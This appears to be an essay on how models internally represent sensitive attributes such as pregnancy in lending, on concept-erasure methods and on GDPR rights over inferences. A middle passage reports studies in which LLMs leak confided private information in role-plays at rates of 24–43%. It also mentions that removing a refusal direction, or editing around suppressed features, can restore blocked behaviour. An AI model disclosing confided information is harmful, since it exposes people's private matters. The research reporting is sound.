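The lender's full model refuses 25% of flagged applicants and 9.4% of the others, a difference of 15.6 points. If clearing the flag would save 60 of the 400 flagged applicants from refusal, as in the earlier calculation, their refusal rate would fall to 10%. The share removed would be 15 / 15.6, or 96%, so the flag would account for nearly all of the difference. (For this calculation the assessor has to keep the cut-off score fixed, rather than let the lender refuse someone else instead.)

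The feature in Gemma did much worse. Installing it reproduced 12% of the natural difference and removing it eliminated 7%, and neither effect was clearly above zero. A set of 147 features that a very small model uses to match verbs to singular or plural subjects scored about 95% on both measures, so the method can detect when a model uses the features being tested.

A third result should make an assessor cautious about declaring a feature unused. In Llama-3.1-8B, installing a representation of unfamiliar names reproduced 89% of the difference, but removing it eliminated only 7%. Che and Li suggest that other parts of the network may compensate for the edit. If removing a representation of pregnancy reduces refusals, the lender has to explain the model's use of a proxy, but if refusals stay the same, the model may either ignore pregnancy or carry the same information elsewhere.

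### Privacy norms in models that leak

*Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) reports a similar gap between what a model represents and what it does for privacy norms. The researchers wrote 500 pairs of information flows, each with one acceptable flow and one unacceptable flow. In one pair, a doctor discusses a patient's depression either with a consulting specialist or with friends at a dinner party. A probe could separate the acceptable flows from the unacceptable ones perfectly in each of four open models. On scenarios from an outside benchmark, ConfAIde, the best score was 0.84, where guessing would score 0.5.

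Wang and colleagues also varied the information type, the recipient and the transmission principle one at a time. The part of the internal state that best distinguished recipients did no better than chance at distinguishing information types or transmission principles, and the same was true of the parts that best distinguished each of those. The models therefore represent three of Nissenbaum's five values separately. Representing a norm takes more than this, since a model can distinguish a journalist from a doctor without having any rule about what to tell them.

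The next experiments tested behaviour with role-plays. In one, the model plays Cameron, whose colleague Alex has confided an eating disorder and asked Cameron to keep it secret. At a team lunch, another colleague asks Cameron what is wrong with Alex. Llama-3.1-8B disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 such scenarios. In 270 ConfAIde scenarios, the four models' leak rates ranged from 24% to 39%.

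Wang and colleagues conclude that the models leak despite representing the right norms, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. In the prompts used for the probes, they asked the model to judge whether a practice was acceptable. They did not ask this in the role-plays, so the models may represent the norm mainly when someone asks about it. The labels also came from their own templates, so the probes measure agreement with those templates more than with the norms of any real setting.

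The interventions reduced leakage, but not reliably. Editing Llama-3.1-8B along all three directions cut its leakage on the ConfAIde scenarios from 24.1% to 2.6%, but editing along any one direction alone raised it to between 53% and 63%. The paper gives two figures, 5.0% and 0.5%, for leakage on the researchers' own scenarios after a stronger combined edit. Only the 0.5% figure matches the reported reduction of 98.8%. In Llama-2, an older model, that stronger edit increased leakage on ConfAIde from 23.7% to 43.3%. A company that edits a model to protect privacy therefore has to retest its outputs.

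### Applying the earlier tests to an unstated representation

Suppose a probe finds that the lender's reduced model represents pregnancy, but nobody has yet shown that the representation affects a decision. Most of the earlier tests are then hard to apply.

| Test | Representation alone | Representation that changes decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual integrity | No recipient, and perhaps no name for the information type | The lender acts on it, but the type still needs a name |
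| Purpose limitation | No separate collection or use to examine | The assessor can compare the use with the stated purpose |
| Data minimisation | No field to delete | The assessor can remove the representation and measure the loss |
| Balance of gain and cost | No refusals to count, only a risk of later misuse | The assessor can count refusals |
| Proxy use | Capacity without use | Capacity and use |

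Contextual integrity needs a flow of information from a sender to a recipient. Nobody at the lender can read the representation, so it is hard to argue that the lender has received information about a pregnancy. A probe can supply the missing information type, but only if somebody thought to look for that attribute. Holmov and colleagues' method also needs a list of attributes in advance. In 2019, Nissenbaum and three colleagues were working on a supplement that would record where data came from, for cases in which information type is no longer reliable. An assessor could then restrict anything the lender computes from card purchases without naming the result, but this rule would also restrict harmless calculations.

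If the representation affects loans, the lender is at least acting on it, and contextual integrity can be applied once someone identifies the type of information involved. The theory is harder to apply to a chatbot that suggests cheaper hotels because it represents its user as poor, since only the user receives anything, and all she receives is a list of hotels. When an assistant writes to somebody else, as in the request for a refrigerator to store insulin, that person is an ordinary recipient.

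Purpose limitation does not help an assessor discover the representation, because the model computes it from the same card statement and in the same calculation as the credit score. Song and Shmatikov argue that learning cannot be a regulated purpose, because nobody can determine everything a model has learned, and so nobody can disclose it or obtain consent for it. This overstates what the law requires, since the GDPR requires organizations to state the purposes of processing, not to list everything in a model's internal state, and consent is only one of its legal grounds. Once the representation affects a loan, the assessor can ask whether anyone reading the lender's form could have predicted that use.

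A new purpose also arises when someone adapts the model to another task. Song and Shmatikov used a small set of labelled photographs to turn a gender classifier into a tool for identifying people. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose attaching a purpose to the model itself, which would forbid this reuse even if the developer had erased the original training photographs. The EDPB's test for whether a model is anonymous would not necessarily forbid it, because the test concerns the extraction of training data. Even if no one could extract data about past borrowers from a lending model, the model could still represent whether each new applicant is pregnant.

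Data minimisation works best on information that somebody can delete. Monteiro and colleagues note that chatbot users can read and delete the memories a platform has saved about them. An internal representation is not a saved entry that users can delete, and the model can compute it again whenever it processes the same conversation. The lender can delete categories of purchases and run the probe after each deletion, but it may have to delete many before the probe can no longer detect the attribute.

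Weighing gain against harm and testing for proxy use are the checks that can be applied most fully to a learned attribute, because both depend on effects. Once an assessor has shown that the model's representation of pregnancy changes its decisions, they can count the pregnant volunteers who were wrongly refused. They can also measure how strongly the representation is associated with pregnancy and how much it influences decisions, as they would for any other component.

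An unused representation could still cause harm, since an engineer could connect it to a decision later. Its legal status is also uncertain, because the CJEU has not ruled on a quantity that nobody reads and no output depends on.

### Removing a concept from the internal state

Instead of deleting inputs, the lender could try to erase pregnancy from the model's internal state. The simplest method uses the direction found by a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the internal numbers. If *r* is the list of internal numbers, *v* the list of weights and *q* a constant, the edit is

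*r*′ = *r* + (*q* − *v*·*r*) *v* / ‖*v*‖²

where *v*·*r* is the probe's reading and ‖*v*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Afterwards the probe reads *q* for every applicant. A new probe may still find pregnancy along another direction. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is a 2023 method that addresses this by calculating the smallest change after which no linear probe can do better than guessing on the data used for the calculation.

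An attribute may still be recoverable when a linear probe can't find it. For example, a model might have two internal numbers, each either +1 or −1, that always match for pregnant applicants and always differ for everyone else. If both signs are equally common in each group, each number has the same average in both groups, and a linear probe finds nothing. But the product of the two numbers is +1 for every pregnant applicant and −1 for everyone else. A more powerful probe could compute that product, and so could a later layer of the lender's own model.

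An edit in one place can also miss other parts of the network that affect the same behaviour. Che and Li tested a direction linked to refusing instructions. Setting it to zero at one layer and one position in the text lowered refusals by 5 percentage points, while removing it at every layer and position lowered them by 45. They also cite Cui and colleagues, who recovered a suppressed behaviour by editing other parts of the internal state while the targeted features stayed fixed.

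Another approach tries to remove information about the sensitive attribute during training. Song and Shmatikov trained a network against an adversary, a second network that tries to guess the attribute from the first network's internal state. Training rewards the first network for doing its task and for making the adversary fail. Song and Shmatikov also tried a method that limits how much information the internal state carries about the attribute and about the input in general.

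The loss of accuracy varied widely. On Twitter, adversarial training reduced the accuracy of the age estimates from 76.2% to 58.0%, but a probe's accuracy at identifying the author fell only from 38.5% to 34.3%. The information-limiting method did much better on photographs of places. Accuracy at telling indoor from outdoor scenes fell only from 91.4% to 89.8%, while a probe's accuracy at identifying the exact type of scene fell from 31.0% to 2.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from guessing. Song and Shmatikov's claim that such methods cannot suppress unwanted attributes is therefore too strong. Removing an attribute reduces accuracy more when the task depends on the features that reveal it.

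Some of the apparent removals were also reversible. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy with which a probe could identify race from the gender classifier from 62.2% to 53.3%. Song and Shmatikov then trained another network to translate the censored internal states into uncensored ones, and accuracy rose to 59.4%. Censoring only the last layers leaves the attribute readable in earlier ones, but censoring the first layer at the strongest setting lowered a gender classifier's accuracy by 45 percentage points.

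All these methods require the lender to specify what to remove. It would need labelled examples of pregnant applicants, and erasing information about pregnancy would not erase information about an illness that nobody had thought of. To measure how much the edit harms the model's predictions, the lender could count the defaulters the edited model misses, as it did when it removed pharmacy purchases. To check whether the edit helps pregnant applicants, it should train a fresh, non-linear probe and, above all, count refusals among pregnant volunteers again. If the model refuses as many of them as before, the edit has not helped them, even if every probe now fails to detect pregnancy.

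## What the person affected can check and contest

A refused applicant cannot run a probe on the lender's model or count how many other flagged applicants it turned down. She has the refusal, her own records and some legal rights. The GDPR gives her the right to see, correct and erase the data a controller holds about her, and to object to their use. These rights work well enough for fixing a misspelt address but are harder to use against a conclusion about her that she has never seen.

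### When producing a score is a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless they are necessary for a contract with her, a law permits them with safeguards, or she explicitly consents. Even then, she may give her view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

Lenders often buy credit scores from agencies, so it can be unclear who made a decision. The leading ruling is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, better known as *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency. SCHUFA uses the behaviour of people with similar characteristics to predict whether a consumer will repay. A lender refused a woman called OQ a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA. She then asked the agency for her data and demanded that it erase some entries she thought were wrong.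 SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

If SCHUFA was right that only the lender had made a decision, OQ could not have required either of them to explain the score. The lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain a decision it had not made. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

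The word "strongly" leaves banks room to argue. A bank that follows the score in 70% of cases could say that it decides for itself, and so could one whose staff approve each refusal with a click. An outsider can't see how often the bank departs from the score. The invented lender has less room to argue, because it scores applicants itself and automatically refuses the riskiest 1,000. The European directive on consumer credit also helps applicants. According to the European Parliament's summary, the right to human intervention applies whenever the assessment "involves automated processing", so applicants don't have to prove that the computer decided alone.

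### What a company has to explain

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a phone company refused a woman called CK a €10-a-month mobile contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score, which showed very good credit.

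An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought CK needed her own data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU did not adopt that list, but held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. However complex the calculation, she must be able to understand which of her data the company used. For a credit profile, a national court could accept an explanation of how much different data would have changed the result.

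Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The CJEU held that a company that makes this objection must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

A short explanation is easier to read than a formula but just as easy to get wrong. Only the phone company's refusal gave CK reason to suspect that her favourable score was not the one it had used. Someone has to check the explanation against the model, and regulators can demand all the information they need to do so. The rule on trade secrets may therefore help a refused applicant more than the explanation does, because it can bring the model before someone able to test it.

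### Rights over inferred data

*Tell me something new* (Custers and Vrabec, 2024) examines how far each GDPR right covers conclusions that a controller has generated. The table gives its findings on the rights that matter most to the applicant.

| Right | Data obtained from her or about her | Inferred data | Categories and profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Rectification | Yes | No | No |
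| Erasure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Objection, and protection from automated decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These findings follow the wording of the law, but Custers and Vrabec favour a broader reading, since people who can see only what they supplied learn nothing new. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling a year later supports them on access. They had doubted that the right of access extended to the profile in which a controller places someone, but the CJEU held that CK could use it to obtain the credit profile the phone company had relied on, if that differed from the one she received.

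Erasure is less powerful than the table suggests. Custers and Vrabec note that a controller that has shared an inference only has to tell the recipients about the erasure request, and doesn't have to do that if it would take disproportionate effort. Deleting one person's data also hardly changes a trained model, and the system may infer the same thing again. Custers and Vrabec compare this to a town hall that deletes a record by hand, after which a nightly update from the central government's database restores it. If the lender deletes a pregnancy label but keeps the card statement and the model, it can produce the label again at the next application.

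The right to object is absolute only for direct marketing. Otherwise it applies when the controller relies on a public interest or a legitimate interest, and the controller can still continue using the data if its reasons are strong enough. A lender that instead relies on the loan contract avoids objections altogether, but it must show that using the card purchase data is objectively indispensable to the contract.

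### A probability with no fact to correct it

The "No" for rectification needs explanation. Custers and Vrabec describe a user who says a company has wrongly inferred her taste in music. The company replies that its method is 95% accurate and that the inference is therefore statistically correct. Custers and Vrabec think the law doesn't settle who is right.

Whether a person can have an inference corrected should depend on what the company recorded. If it recorded "likes jazz" for a user who hates jazz, the record is false, however good the method that produced it. If it recorded "95% likely to like jazz", her dislike doesn't refute the record, because the figure describes people with similar records. A company that stored the first claim should not be able to defend it as if it had stored the second. Custers and Vrabec accept that a man recorded as female in a database can demand a correction,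 and he should be able to do so whether a clerk or a model made the mistake.

Predictions are harder to check. If a company estimates that someone has a 75% chance of developing cancer within five years, Custers and Vrabec note, she cannot tell whether the estimate was correct even after the five years are over. A loan applicant given a 15% risk of default has the same problem. Repaying the loan does not show that the estimate was wrong, because the lender expected 85 of every 100 borrowers like her to repay. If the lender refuses her, there is no outcome to compare with the estimate.

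A regulator, for instance, could still check such a figure, but only across many people. It could take all the borrowers the lender had rated a 15% risk and count how many defaulted. If 30% or 5% did, the lender's estimates are wrong. The applicant can't do this with her own file, and she has no general right to see anyone else's.

Companies could use this to avoid corrections by attaching a percentage to every label and declaring it incapable of error. But a probability depends on the evidence behind it. The lender's estimate of a 30% chance of pregnancy is reasonable when it knows only the woman's purchases, but not once she proves that she is not pregnant. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, so she has a good argument that the lender must recalculate. Adding a note to her file would not be enough. The GDPR lets people complete incomplete data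 with a statement, but Custers and Vrabec observe that companies usually store such statements where their analytical software does not use them.

### Three faults and their remedies

An inference may be false. If the lender writes "pregnant" in the files of all 400 flagged applicants, 280 of the entries are false, including one about a woman who bought a cot for her sister. The remedy is to correct her entry and score her again without the inference. She may have to supply evidence, but a controller cannot demand whatever evidence it likes. McCann FitzGerald's *Signposts from Luxembourg* summarises *Deldits* (2025, case C-247/23), in which the CJEU held that an authority may require relevant and sufficient evidence before it corrects a person's recorded gender, but not proof of surgery. By the same reasoning, a lender that guessed at a pregnancy could hardly insist on a medical test before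 withdrawing the guess.

Correction does not help the 120 flagged applicants who are pregnant, because the label is accurate. They object that the lender should not consider pregnancy when deciding whether to lend. They need the lender to delete the label and stop using whatever produced it, which may mean removing the pharmacy and baby-goods purchases or erasing the concept of pregnancy from the model's internal state. The ban on special category data gives them a stronger ground than a general objection, because the lender cannot overcome the ban by showing that the label predicts default. They may also want compensation. McCann FitzGerald reports that in *Quirin Privatbank* (2025) the CJEU accepted that fear and annoyance caused by a breach can be harm that justifies compensation.

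These remedies do not help someone whose score is accurate on average but wrong about her. The full model refuses 100 flagged applicants, of whom 85 would have repaid. It misjudges those 85 even if it predicts the group's 15 defaults exactly. Custers and Vrabec trace the problem to profiles that are accurate for a group but not for each of its members. These applicants have no false entry to correct, and deleting the score would leave the lender with no assessment. They need someone to review the decision using evidence that the model lacked. For example, an applicant might show that her employer will pay her full salary during parental leave, which addresses the concern that made the purchases predictive.

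The lender would have to consider that evidence but would not have to lend. Letting loan officers override scores is also risky, because they may be less accurate than the model and may bring their own prejudices. A review is easier to defend if the officer records which new fact changed the result, so that someone can later check whether such facts predict repayment. Even a good review helps only people who ask for one. The right to reasonable inferences that Wachter and Mittelstadt propose would also help people who don't ask, because the lender would have to justify its use of purchase data before it refused anyone.

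### What a refused applicant would find out

Suppose a flagged applicant asks the hypothetical lender for everything it holds on her and an explanation of the refusal. She should receive her application form, repayment record, card statement and risk score, as well as the word "pregnant" if the lender stored it.

If the lender computes only *h*, no field is labelled "pregnancy". She could argue that her value of *h* is personal data because it affects her loan, but a copy would show her only a number, such as 0.83. The lender cannot tell her that *h* represents pregnancy if nobody there has found out. Whether she discovers the flag will depend on how the lender explains the score.

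Imagine that the lender refuses anyone with a risk score above 50. Her income, debts and repayment history contribute 44 points and her purchases of folic acid, maternity clothes and a cot contribute 9, for a total of 53. The lender could truthfully give either of these explanations:

- With €300 more income a month, her score would have been 49 and she would have received the loan.
- Without those three purchases, her score would have been 44 and she would have received the loan.

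Anyone who read the second explanation would recognise the pregnancy. The first is equally true and sounds more helpful, but it conceals the pregnancy. The CJEU mentioned explanations of this kind as something a court could accept, but did not decide who chooses which data to vary. A lender given the choice will naturally prefer to vary income. The applicant should ask a specific question, such as whether the result would have been different without her purchases from pharmacies and baby shops. In the earlier calculation, clearing the flag would reverse the decision for 60 of the 100 flagged applicants whom the lender refuses. Those 60 would get the answer yes, and the other 40 would learn that the purchases did not change their result.

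She can ask that question only because she suspects the answer. If the model had based its prediction on her buying less wine, taking more taxis and choosing unscented soap, a complete list of the purchases that lowered her chances would probably just puzzle her.

Several applicants could learn more by comparing their explanations. If 50 of them did so and most of the explanations mentioned soap, they might work out what they had in common, or at least give a regulator a reason to test the model. Workers, including Uber drivers, have already used access requests to defend their rights. According to a European Trade Union Institute study reported by Turki (2026) in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, the proposed reform of the GDPR would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

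### What chatbot users can see and delete

Chatbot users can see part of what a company stores about them without making a legal request, because the main assistants let them read and delete saved memories. Monteiro and colleagues describe these memories as facts extracted from what users typed, either word for word or, as in ChatGPT's saved memories, in paraphrase. Inferences may not appear on the memory page, because a model can make them while it writes an answer.

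A memory page might show that a user asked for help with a sick-leave email, but not that the assistant treats her as someone under pressure at work. The page also does little to help her decide what to delete, because people struggle to anticipate what a language model can infer from a text, according to research that Monteiro and colleagues cite.

Older advertising dashboards revealed more. Google and Facebook showed people interests the companies had inferred, and Monteiro and colleagues cite studies in which users were often surprised by these profiles and changed entries in them. Their own research tool also links each inference to the messages behind it. A user could then correct a label based on a misunderstanding, such as one drawn from a job advertisement she pasted in, or delete a message that revealed something true about her.

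A company that offered this to everyone would have to generate and display the inferences, including some its assistant might never have made. A user who wanted to know whether the assistant had guessed at an illness would then have a written guess about her health in her account. The company could reduce that risk by producing the list only when she asks for it and deleting it when she closes the page.
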